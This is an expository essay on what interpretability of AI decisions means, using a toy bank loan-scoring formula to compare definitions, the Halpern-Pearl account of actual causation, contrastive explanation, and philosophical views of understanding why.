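# Interpretability as human understanding: what it means for a person to grasp the cause of an AI decision

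## What does it mean to say that a person can interpret an AI system?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of an AI system's decision. It matters most when people have to act on decisions they cannot easily check. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) named medicine, criminal justice and financial markets as areas where people's inability to understand the models in use seems to be a problem. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that nobody needs an explanation when a system sorts mail by postal code, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. They argue that people need explanations when they care about something, such as fairness, that they cannot fully specify as a target for the system, and so want to inspect its reasoning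 instead.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. The main candidates sound alike but require different tests, and a model can pass one and fail another.

### A small loan model

A model is a rule, usually in the form of a computer program, that turns an input into an output. Suppose a bank decides on loans with this one:

score = 3 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) − 2 × missed payments + 1 × years in job

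The bank approves the loan if the score is 10 or more and refuses it otherwise. The three facts about the applicant are the model's input features. The numbers 3, −2 and 1 are its weights, and each weight is the amount the score changes when its feature goes up by one. The output, approval or refusal, is the decision. Researchers use the word "decision" broadly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) applies it to any output of an AI system, including the label a program gives to a picture.

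An applicant earns €40,000, has missed three payments and has spent two years in her job. Her score is 12 − 6 + 2 = 8, so the bank refuses her a loan. An explanation is information that someone offers her about why the bank refused. The bank might tell her that her missed payments took six points off her score, and that if she had missed only two, she would have scored 10 and got the loan.

The weights here are invented. In machine learning, a training procedure would set them from records of past loans. A large modern model has billions of weights, most of which correspond to nothing a bank clerk has a name for, but real lenders do use models roughly like this one. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason for the choice. Logistic regression also multiplies each feature by a weight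 and adds up the results.

### Three definitions, three tests

Miller's definition of interpretability is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He credits it to Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, who had surveyed work on explanation in machine learning. Many people know the sentence with "a human" in place of "an observer". That wording comes from the chapter *Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook, which attributes it to Miller. The change is slight, since Miller writes about people throughout, though "observer" would also let in another computer program. Under this definition the bank succeeds if the applicant can grasp what brought about her refusal. (Miller adds that people usually want to know why they got this outcome instead of another one that they expected.)

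In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable when its users can "correctly and efficiently predict" what it will produce. This replaces understanding with something easier to observe, the accuracy and speed of users' predictions. Their method picks a few images to represent a large collection, some typical (prototypes) and some atypical (criticisms). In a pilot study, which Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces in slides about the paper, four people saw groups of animal pictures and had to assign a new picture to one of the groups. They got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 56% with all the images. But they were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 when criticisms were added. The most accurate condition was therefore not the fastest, although with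 four participants the differences could easily be noise. Molnar's paraphrase of the definition, that a person can "consistently predict the model's result", omits speed.

Predicting a decision and understanding its cause can each occur without the other. Suppose the bank lends to almost every applicant with an income above €50,000 and almost none with less. A clerk who has noticed this can predict most decisions from income alone without knowing that missed payments count. The refused applicant knows what led to her refusal, but she cannot predict how the bank will treat her neighbour because nobody has told her the other weights.

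Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, conclude that a user's ability to predict the output is "essential (but not enough)". To be sure that a person's predictions always match the model's outputs, a tester would have to check every possible input. Even black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels allow 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30, so any real test covers only a tiny fraction of them. And as in the clerk's case, a run of right answers does not establish that the person correctly understands the model's inner workings.

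Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or to present it "in understandable terms". The bank meets this definition if it can put its rule into words that an applicant follows, but the definition does not specify what she must then be able to do, such as predict the next decision or account for the last one. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, finds this definition vaguer than Miller's but essentially consistent with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and they spend most of their paper on how to test explanations, with and without human subjects.

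### Interpretability and explainability

One common usage distinguishes interpretability from explainability by what a person needs in order to understand the model. XAI Tutorials' *Terminology*, a page from an online course, defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand a model's internal mechanics "without external tools". Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain the model's behaviour in human terms, which often requires post-hoc methods. These are separate methods that produce an explanation after the fact and leave the model unchanged. In this usage, the bank's loan model is interpretable because anyone can read its formula. If the bank kept the formula secret, the model would be at best explainable. An outside auditor could still submit the same application many times with small changes, see which changes flipped the answer, and report that missed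 payments weigh heavily.

Researchers use this split today. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) presents a system that rates the credibility of web domains, and acknowledges that nobody can fully interpret it at the level of its parameters. The paper claims that the system still offers insight, because each module in the chain gives a justification for its output and the last step is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a reader can follow. It does not evaluate how good those justifications are, which is a large omission because a justification can sound reasonable and have little to do with what caused the output.

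Other authors distinguish the two words differently or not at all. Miller treats them as equivalent and reserves "explanation" for one of several ways an observer can come to understand a decision; another is to build a system whose decisions are easy to follow. Molnar also uses the words interchangeably, and the course page notes that the distinction is not universal. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "explainability" in a third way, to mean that scientists can connect what a model has learned to existing knowledge of their field. In this sense, a banker who reads the weight on missed payments off the loan model's formula is only interpreting the model. To explain it, the banker would have to work out that the weight reflects what economists know about default.

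Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that people who call neural networks unexplainable have confused explaining with understanding. They examine four standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation and find that, on each of them, a more complicated explanation is still an explanation, though people are less likely to understand it. They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to get a more understandable one. For example, the full calculation 12 − 6 + 2 = 8 explains the refusal, and "too many missed payments" is an interpretation of that calculation. A network with a billion weights also has a full calculation that explains its output just as well, but no human can take it in. This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the whole difficulty one of understanding, as Miller's definition did.

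The phrase "without external tools" is also hard to apply, as Scorzato argues against the definition of Kim and colleagues. If users are allowed tools to predict a model's results, they can use an identical copy of the model, which makes every neural network perfectly interpretable. If they are not, most of modern science fails the test, since even leading experts need computers to work out what their theories predict. Scorzato grants that the definition worked for the picture-sorting task, where the only tool was human eyesight. For other tasks, somebody has to decide whether pencils, calculators and spreadsheets count as tools. That decision hardly affects whether a person can interpret the loan model, but it would settle the question if the model had three hundred features.

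### Several ideas under one word

Lipton argues that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that researchers use the word for two broad families of properties. The first is transparency, which concerns how the model works, and the second is post-hoc explanation, which concerns what information the model can give its user besides its output.

Transparency comes at three levels. At the first, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time. At the second, decomposability, each part has a plain meaning on its own. At the third, people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will always settle on the same weights. The loan model does well on all three, but it could easily lose one and keep the others. Suppose the bank replaced "missed payments" with an index computed from forty account records. The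 formula would still have three terms and be easy to calculate, but nobody could say what the second term meant. Weights on ordinary features can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who took a positive weight at face value could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

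This is why Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted features as the loan model does, are more interpretable than neural networks. The claim holds for the training procedure, since mathematicians can prove things about how linear models are trained. At the other two levels, it depends on the model. No one can work through a linear model with thousands of features. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model also often needs heavily processed features that mean nothing to people, while the network may use raw data that they recognise.

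Post-hoc explanation works on models that nobody can read, without making them less accurate. Lipton points out that it is also the only kind of interpretability humans have, since people readily explain their choices but no one can inspect the workings of the brain that made them. But these explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination, and a developer who tunes a model's explanations until users like them could unintentionally build a system that does the same. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which sense they mean and show that the model is interpretable in that sense.

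That advice has not ended the search for definitions. *GFGE*, a paper from October 2026, distinguishes five capacities: interpretability of the data, interpretability of the model, interpretability of the explanation, explainability of the result, and post-hoc interpretability. Its main purpose is to separate what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand. The bank's analyst may be able to inspect the formula and the data, while the applicant may read the refusal letter and still not understand the decision. The paper adds that none of the five capacities guarantees that an explanation is accurate or helps the user.

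### Interpretable to whom?

If interpretability depends on what a person understands, it ought to vary from person to person. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that a model is interpretable only to a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people affected by a decision, each with their own goals. The bank's risk officer may understand the loan formula even if an applicant who has never seen a negative weight does not. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the available time and the scope of the question also matter. A doctor at a bedside has moments to take in an explanation, while a scientist may have days. Someone whose loan application has failed wants the reasons for that one decision, while a person looking for bias wants the general pattern. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should name their intended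 audience and the decisions their work is meant to support.

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability mathematically, relative to a given user and the set of models that this user can reason about. The user can predict a model if two procedures give the same answer for every input. In the first, an applicant's details are translated into the user's own terms and the user's mental model produces an answer. In the second, the real model runs first and its output is translated into those terms. Interpretability also requires that the model keep only the information that matters for the task, that its concepts mean what the user means by them, and that it come from the set the user can reason about. For someone who thinks only in straight-line relationships, the model must therefore be linear too. The condition on concepts matters because an applicant who takes "missed" to mean "never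 paid", when the bank counts any payment that arrives a day late as missed, can know all three weights and still get her own score wrong. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sets similar conditions for a "bounded user", one with limited powers of calculation.

Fitting the definition to the user is risky. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that researchers who favour the structure that people find natural may overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour. A user could then be comfortable with a description that leaves out part of the cause.

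On the rival view, interpretability is a property of the model. For Gambhir and colleagues it is "primarily a feature of the form of the model". Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, and by the same reasoning the bank could change the weight on income from 3 to 7 without making its rule any harder to interpret. They allow for exceptions, such as a weight of zero, which removes a term and makes the model simpler. Scorzato reaches the same position from Miller's own definition. On his reading, the cause of a model's predictions is the full set of assumptions that someone would need in order to reproduce them. Interpretability is the simplicity of that set, which he measures by the length of its shortest possible statement, regardless of any individual's skill. He estimates that a typical scientific model, together with the background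 science it relies on, takes between a hundred and ten thousand characters to state. Stating the loan model would take a line for the formula and a few more for how the bank measures each feature. Stating a neural network would take all its weights, unless someone found a shorter way.

The two views require different tests of interpretability. If interpretability lies in the model's form, an engineer or regulator can check it from the model alone, before anyone has used it, and will get the same result every time. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes a procedure of this kind. Experts in a field set a list of constraints, for example that the model uses few features or that its output only moves in one direction as a given feature rises, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets them all. This is meant to prevent disagreement about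 how interpretable a model is. If interpretability lies in the relation between model and audience, no such check can be final. Someone has to show the model to the people concerned and test what they understand, and the result may differ for another audience.

The formal view has the better measurements, but it still depends on facts about people. Gambhir and colleagues describe interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe the model. Scorzato's measure can rank two models by length, but it doesn't give a length at which a model becomes understandable, and setting one would require facts about readers. The insurance proposal relies on experts to guess which constraints help. It is reasonable to guess that people understand short models with few features better than long ones, but testing that guess requires experiments with people.

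## What is the cause of an AI decision?

Miller's definition of interpretability refers to "the cause" of a decision, but most decisions have several causes. Which of them answers "why?" depends partly on what the person asking wants to know. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out fairly exact accounts of causation that apply to the bank's loan model without much trouble, but these accounts do not usually identify a single reason to put in a refusal letter.

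### Causes as things that make a difference

Most modern accounts begin with the idea that a cause makes a difference. In the best-known version, which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973, event e causally depends on event c if e would not have happened without c. To judge that, one imagines a world as close as possible to the actual one but without c, and asks whether e still occurs. Lawyers use a similar "but-for" test when they ask whether a crash would have happened but for the faulty brakes.

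The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds back. If the first had never taken aim, the second would have killed the dictator, so the death does not depend on the first assassin. Lewis responded by looking for a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, because by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's aim. No such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

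On interventionist accounts, C is a cause of E if changing C in the right way would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why the way C is changed matters. A fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and also brings a storm, so low readings and storms go together, but turning the needle by hand does not bring rain. If the person turning the needle matches it to the air pressure, however, low readings will still come before storms, which could make the readings seem to cause the storms. The change therefore has to be "surgical", meaning that it can affect E only through C.

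This account suits software well. A bank can change one number on an application, leave the rest alone and run the model again, whereas nobody can rerun an assassination with one person missing.

### Halpern and Pearl's three conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular way to make this precise is to use structural equations. Each relevant variable gets an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. The loan model already has this form. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such equations to define an actual cause, which is a cause of one particular event, such as this refusal, rather than a general truth such as "missed payments lower scores". They published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives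 the simplest version.

Write M for the model (the variables and their equations), u for the background circumstances that fix the inputs, X = x for the candidate cause and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: for some set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
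- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

The sign ⊨ means "in this model and these circumstances, it is true that", and the square brackets mean "if someone set these variables to these values". X can be one variable or several. When W is empty, AC2 is the plain but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant extras from the cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

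The set W is needed for cases like the two assassins. Suppose the bank's program checks a fraud list first and works out a score only if the applicant's name is not on it. It refuses a man who is on the list and whose score would have been 3. Without the listing, the program would have scored him and refused him anyway, so the but-for test does not count the listing as a cause. AC2 lets us hold fixed the fact that the scoring step did not refuse him. Taking his name off the list then removes the refusal, so the listing is a cause. The low score is not a cause, because whatever we hold fixed, changing the score still leaves him refused for being on the list. Halpern's own example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, has the same structure.

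Now imagine a second program that always runs both checks and refuses anyone who fails either. It would give every applicant the same answer as the first program, but the cause of this man's refusal would now be the listing and the low score together. So someone who knew the output for every possible input might still not know what caused a given decision. They would also need to know the steps the program took to reach it.

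### Two refused applicants

Applicant A earns €30,000, has missed two payments and has spent four years in her job. Applicant B earns €20,000, has missed four payments and has spent one year in his. The loan model scores A at 9 and B at −1, so the bank refuses both. Suppose the bank counts income only up to €50,000 and time in a job only up to ten years. The table shows what the model would do if some of their details were different.

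| Case | Income (€10,000s) | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, actual | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | refusal |
| A, one fewer missed payment | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | approval |
| A, one more year | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | approval |
| A, €10,000 more income | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | approval |
| B, actual | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | refusal |
| B, highest income | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | refusal |
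| B, no missed payments | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | refusal |
| B, longest time in job | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 | refusal |
| B, highest income and no missed payments | 5 | 0 | 1 | 16 | approval |
| B, highest income and longest time in job | 5 | 4 | 10 | 17 | approval |
| B, no missed payments and longest time in job | 2 | 0 | 10 | 16 | approval |

For Applicant A, each of the three facts passes the but-for test. Halpern proves that anything that passes this test is a cause under all three versions of the definition. The refusal of A's application therefore has three causes, and the definition does not rank them.

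None of applicant B's three facts is a cause by itself under the 2015 version, because changing any one of them would still leave him refused. Each pair of facts is a cause, and each single fact is what Halpern calls part of a cause. All three facts together are not a cause, because AC3 rules out a set when a smaller one will do. The two older versions count each fact as a cause in its own right, because they let us consider circumstances that did not occur. For example, if B had earned €50,000, his missed payments would have mattered.

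The same split appears in Halpern's example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone. He grants that the older versions arguably have an advantage here because they call the lightning a cause and not just part of one. The new version's advantage is that it distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match. He says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. The dispute is partly about words. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, report that Halpern prefers the 2015 version but suggests reading its "causes" as complete causes and calling each part simply a cause. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) repeats his result that every part of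 a cause in the new version is a cause in both older ones.

What counts as a cause here depends largely on the caps. If the bank counted income up to €60,000, raising B's income to that level would be enough to lift his score to 18 − 8 + 1 = 11, and his low income would become a cause by itself. The higher cap would widen the range of alternatives we are willing to consider without changing anything about B.

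A measure of responsibility does not separate the causes either. Miller describes one by Chockler and Halpern, in which a fact has responsibility 1/(N + 1) for an outcome, where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that fact. Each of A's three facts scores 1, and each of B's scores 1/2 because one other change would make it decisive. The measure matches human judgement fairly well in at least one setting. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams count triangles in pictures and win or lose on their combined accuracy, and the formula predicted how players shared out responsibility better than two rival models did. But it ignores the size and difficulty of each change, so another year in the job counts the same as another €10,000 of income.

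Lewis thought cases with more than enough causes were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear intuitions about them. A lender cannot easily ignore such cases, since many applicants who fall well short of the threshold will be like B.

### How people choose among causes

People rarely want every cause. Miller mentions a psychology experiment that used a story about a fatal car accident. The story is a few paragraphs long, and its full causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People who ask why the accident happened expect to hear only one or two of these causes, and they tend to agree on which.

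The choice depends mainly on the contrast case, the outcome the person expected instead. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unsaid. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about the mythos of interpretability) gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine happened this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it happened in India and not in other countries.

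The explanation for Applicant A's refusal also depends on the comparison. If the bank approved a colleague with the same salary and the same four years in the job but no missed payments, her missed payments explain the difference. If it approved a neighbour who has also missed two payments and spent four years in a job but earns €50,000, her income explains it. If it approved her a year ago, when she earned the same and had not yet missed any payments, the explanation is again her missed payments. It cannot be her time in the job, which has grown since then and raised her score.

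Miller illustrates the point with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in pictures. A user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The number of legs would not explain why the program labelled a picture as a fly instead of a beetle, because both have six. That answer would need another difference, such as the number of eyes, which is five for a fly and two for a beetle in Miller's simplified table.

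But even here, the contrast leaves more than one candidate. In the same table, spiders and beetles also differ in how many eyes they have, whether those eyes are compound, and how many wings they have. The answer about legs is good, but an answer about wings would have been just as true. Peter Lipton lists the problem of several differences among the questions his account leaves open.

People narrow down the causes further by looking for what was unusual. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, faulty seals and oxygen in the air were both necessary for the explosion, but only the seals sound like an explanation, since there is oxygen at every launch. In the experiment with the car accident, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that the victim took an unusual route home tended to change the route, and those who read that he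 left work early tended to change the time. If most of the bank's applicants have never missed a payment, A's two missed payments will probably stand out in the same way, although one more year in her job would also have got her the loan.

People are also more likely to imagine undoing events that someone could have controlled. Miller describes a study by Girotto and colleagues about a man who gets home too late to save his wife. Three of the things that delayed him were outside his control, and the fourth was his decision to stop at a bar. When asked what they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him. McCloy and Byrne then found that, among events a person could control, people were more likely to name those they thought inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger. The choice also depends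 on whose side people take. When Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine themselves in the family of the teenager whose truck hit the car, the participants more often undid something the teenager had done.

These experiments all date from before 2018 and are about accidents and family tragedies. A reasonable guess is that people treat software decisions similarly, but the experiments did not test that. If they do, most people would pick A's missed payments as the cause, because they are unusual, were probably within her control, and carry some blame. The formula does not single them out. If A wants a loan, a different cause may be the most useful one, because she cannot undo a missed payment but can wait a year, after which her score will be 10 if nothing else changes.

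### Does the contrast add anything?

One objection is that contrastive explanation is just ordinary causal explanation with an extra step. The bank had to either refuse A or approve her, so whatever explains the refusal also rules out the approval. On this view, we explain why P happened rather than Q by explaining P and then pointing out that P and Q could not both have happened. Peter Lipton calls this the exclusion model and associates it with the philosopher Dennis Temple.

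He replies that many contrasts are between things that could both have happened. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's illness did not protect Jones, so the exclusion model cannot explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that only Smith had untreated syphilis. Similarly, the bank could have approved both A and her colleague.

The exclusion model also has a problem with contrasts that do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a high-altitude race, and Johnson and Williams both run especially well at altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams. If the model were right, anything that explained Johnson's victory over one rival would also explain the victory over the other.

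Lewis suggested that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. By this test, an invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford, even if Oxford had invited him too. That cannot be right, so Lipton proposes a stricter condition, that the cause of P must have no counterpart in the case of Q. This rules out the Monash explanation, because an invitation from Oxford would be a counterpart.

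The replies succeed against the exclusion model, but the objection still has some force when a decision has only two possible outcomes. If A asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, and has nobody else in mind, then Q is "not P". Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering such a question means giving all the causes of P, so the contrast does not narrow A's three causes. A contrast helps when A has a real comparison in mind, such as a colleague, an earlier decision or a third possible outcome like a smaller loan, and the explainer knows which one, though A may well not say.

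Miller later turned contrastive explanation into a formal definition, built on Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation. In it, a cause is a pair consisting of what was the case and what would have been the case instead, such as two missed payments and one missed payment. McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition inherits faults from Halpern and Pearl's. If a listener in the forest fire example considers every combination of lightning and match possible, Halpern and Pearl's definition gives no explanation of the fire. Halpern's newer definition gives the lightning and the match, as expected, and also the fire itself, which it classes as a trivial explanation. McAreavey and Liu therefore keep Miller's pairs but replace the definition of explanation on which they were built.

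In these formal accounts, what counts as an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. Under the older account, an explanation must include something the listener was not sure of, and under the newer one, an explanation without this is trivial. This matters for A, who knows her income and payment record but not what the bank's model does with them.

### Where the cause lies

In the rest of Miller's dialogue, the user keeps asking why, and the answers move further from the picture. When the user asks why the program inferred eight legs, it highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". Finally, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

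Applicant A's refusal also has causes in all of these places. Her two missed payments are a cause in the input. The weight of −2 is a cause in the model, since with a weight of −1 she would have scored 11. The training data are a cause of that weight. If past customers who missed payments had repaid their loans as reliably as everyone else, the training procedure would probably have given missed payments little weight. The model's objective is also a cause. Somebody at the bank chose it, perhaps to predict who will repay, but could have chosen to predict which customers will bring in the most profit. The objective and the data shape the weights, and the weights and the input produce the decision.

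Halpern's definition is always relative to a model. It can count any of these as a cause, but only if the modeller includes it as a variable in M, however much it mattered. If a bank includes only the applicant's details as variables, it will always find the cause of a refusal in those details.

The word "why" is also ambiguous. Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?", which is about what produced something, and "what for?", which is about its purpose. Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. If A asks why a missed payment lowers the score by two points, the "how come?" answer is that the training procedure derived that number from records of past loans. The "what for?" answer is that the bank wants to avoid lending to people who will not repay. The number two may serve no purpose,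 like the roundness of a planet, but the decision to use a scoring model does, like the roundness of a ball bearing. The answer about the octopus is a "what for?" answer, because it gives the program's purpose but does not explain how the program processed the picture.

A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and these need not be what produced it. Suppose the bank tells A that people who miss payments are more likely to default. This may be true and an excellent reason to refuse her, but it would still be true if the model had ignored missed payments and refused her because of her postcode. To find out whether missed payments were a cause, someone has to change them and see whether the decision changes. Miller allows that a convincing explanation could sometimes be preferable to a more likely one if the aim is to win a person's trust. Such an explanation might persuade A to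 accept the refusal, but it would not make the decision more interpretable to her under Miller's own definition, because she would have misunderstood the cause.

Finally, a factor that causes a decision may not cause the outcome the decision concerns. A weather program that reads a barometer will forecast a storm when someone turns the needle by hand, so the reading causes the forecast, but it does not cause a storm. Similarly, missed payments can cause a refusal whether or not they help cause a default. Some other trouble, such as illness, may lead to both the missed payments and the default.

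The difference also affects what an applicant can do with an explanation. On the bank's computer, raising A's income by €10,000 reverses the refusal, because everything else on the form stays the same. In real life, she might get the extra money by changing employers, which would reset her years in the job to zero. Her score would then be 12 − 4 + 0 = 8, and the bank would refuse her again.

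## What does it take to grasp a cause?

Suppose the bank tells Applicant A that it refused her loan because of her missed payments. She believes this, and it is true. But she doesn't know whether she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, or whether another year in her job would have made up for both. She knows a cause of the decision, yet many philosophers would deny that she understands why the bank refused her.

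An older view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, does not allow for this gap. As Grimm describes it in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, to understand why something happened is to know its cause. Peter Lipton wrote that this takes no "superknowledge, but simply more knowledge". In Duncan Pritchard's counterexample, a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says that the wiring was faulty. The boy now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, since a reliable source told him so in words he can follow. But he has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down.

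Applicant A is in much the same position as the boy. Two other people help to test what she lacks. A clerk has memorised the bank's decisions on five hundred past applications but doesn't know how the bank reached them. A broker believes that the bank decides by age, which is not in the formula. The broker still predicts most decisions correctly, because older customers tend to earn more and to have spent longer in their jobs. Participants in experiments have also made mostly correct predictions and then named the wrong rule.

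### What someone who understands can do

Alison Hills makes Pritchard's point with an example from ethics, which Grimm recounts. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone learns this from a reliable authority. This person may still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions. Hills thinks they lack certain abilities. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) lists some that Hills considers characteristic of understanding why: following an explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases.

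Applicant A can repeat the bank's explanation but cannot draw conclusions from it, and the clerk has no explanation to follow. The broker is harder to exclude, because the broker can explain the bank's decisions fluently and is usually right about new applicants. Hills can still exclude the broker because she thinks understanding requires a correct belief about the reason as well as the abilities. A test of the abilities alone would exclude the broker only if it included unusual applicants, such as a young person with a high income and a long time in one job.

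### Seeing what depends on what

Grimm thinks these examples refute only a thin version of the older view. He gives the example of someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. They know a necessary truth without seeing that it could not be otherwise. Telling them that it is necessary does not help, because they would then be taking two things on trust. Similarly, a person can accept that the wiring caused the fire without seeing how the fire depended on the wiring. Grimm says that if the boy sees that the house would probably still be standing had the wiring been sound, he knows the cause in a way that amounts to understanding.

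Grimm argues that understanding comes in degrees, so the boy can have some understanding of the cause even though he can't say what it was about the wiring that started the fire. When Grimm's eyes water over a chopping board, he understands that the onions are responsible. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are involved understands more, and could say that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. If understanding required the chemist's knowledge, it would be hard to say why it shouldn't also require basic physics, and people would then understand very little of what they think they understand. On this account, people understand more when they can answer more "what if things were different?" questions, a phrase Grimm takes from the philosopher James Woodward.

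So Applicant A has a little understanding as soon as she sees that fewer missed payments might have got her the loan, even if she can't say how many fewer. Grimm wonders whether anyone can accept a "because" statement without seeing this much. Someone who seems to do so may only be repeating words, or may only believe that whatever the fire chief said is true. He leaves the question open, since either answer is consistent with his view.

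The clerk is a harder case for Grimm. Suppose the bank rounds income to whole tens of thousands, from zero to five, and counts up to twelve missed payments and up to ten years in a job. There are then 6 × 13 × 11 = 858 possible applications, and a clerk could memorise the decision on every one. This clerk could say how the bank would have treated any change to A's application. But if the bank lowered its pass mark from 10 to 8, the clerk could not say whether A would now get her loan, because the memorised list contains decisions and no scores. Anyone who knew the formula would see that A, with a score of 9, would get it. We can therefore distinguish the clerk from someone who understands the model by asking about a different rule, but not by asking about different inputs.

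The broker claims to see a dependence that does not exist. Grimm allows for such mistakes, and asking the broker about different inputs will expose this one. The broker would wrongly say that A could have got the loan if she had been ten years older with the same income, payment record and time in her job. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the range and precision of a person's predictions as a rough measure of understanding, but warns against equating the two, because prediction is only one criterion.

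### Grasping a correct explanation

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that understanding why something happened means grasping a correct explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of statements that fit together in a certain way, so a person has to grasp both the statements and how they fit together. Suppose a student knows Newton's laws, and knows from a reliable teacher that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. If the student doesn't see how they follow, the student doesn't understand Kepler's laws. Likewise, the bank could give A its whole formula and assure her that it leads to a refusal, and she might still not see how.

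"Grasp" is a metaphor, and Strevens did not try to explain it fully in 2013. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it accurately and across a wide range of cases. He describes a biology student who learns by rote the formulas for "effective population", an adjusted population size that makes a simplified model give better answers. The student gets the exercises right but cannot work out the effective population of a group that none of the formulas covers. In Strevens's view, the student has some grasp of the property, but far less than an expert has.

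The bank's definition of a "missed" payment therefore matters. An applicant who does not know that it includes late payments will not recognise some of her own missed payments, so she cannot fully grasp an explanation that mentions them. Marking them on her statement would not help, because Strevens does not count recognition that relies on other people's labels.

Hills's approach suggests that people grasp something better if they can also use it to draw further conclusions. Strevens disagrees. He thinks a child who has just learned what a prime number is has a firm grasp of the idea, even if all the child can do with it is check whether a number like 41 is prime. He thinks using the idea well takes a further kind of understanding.

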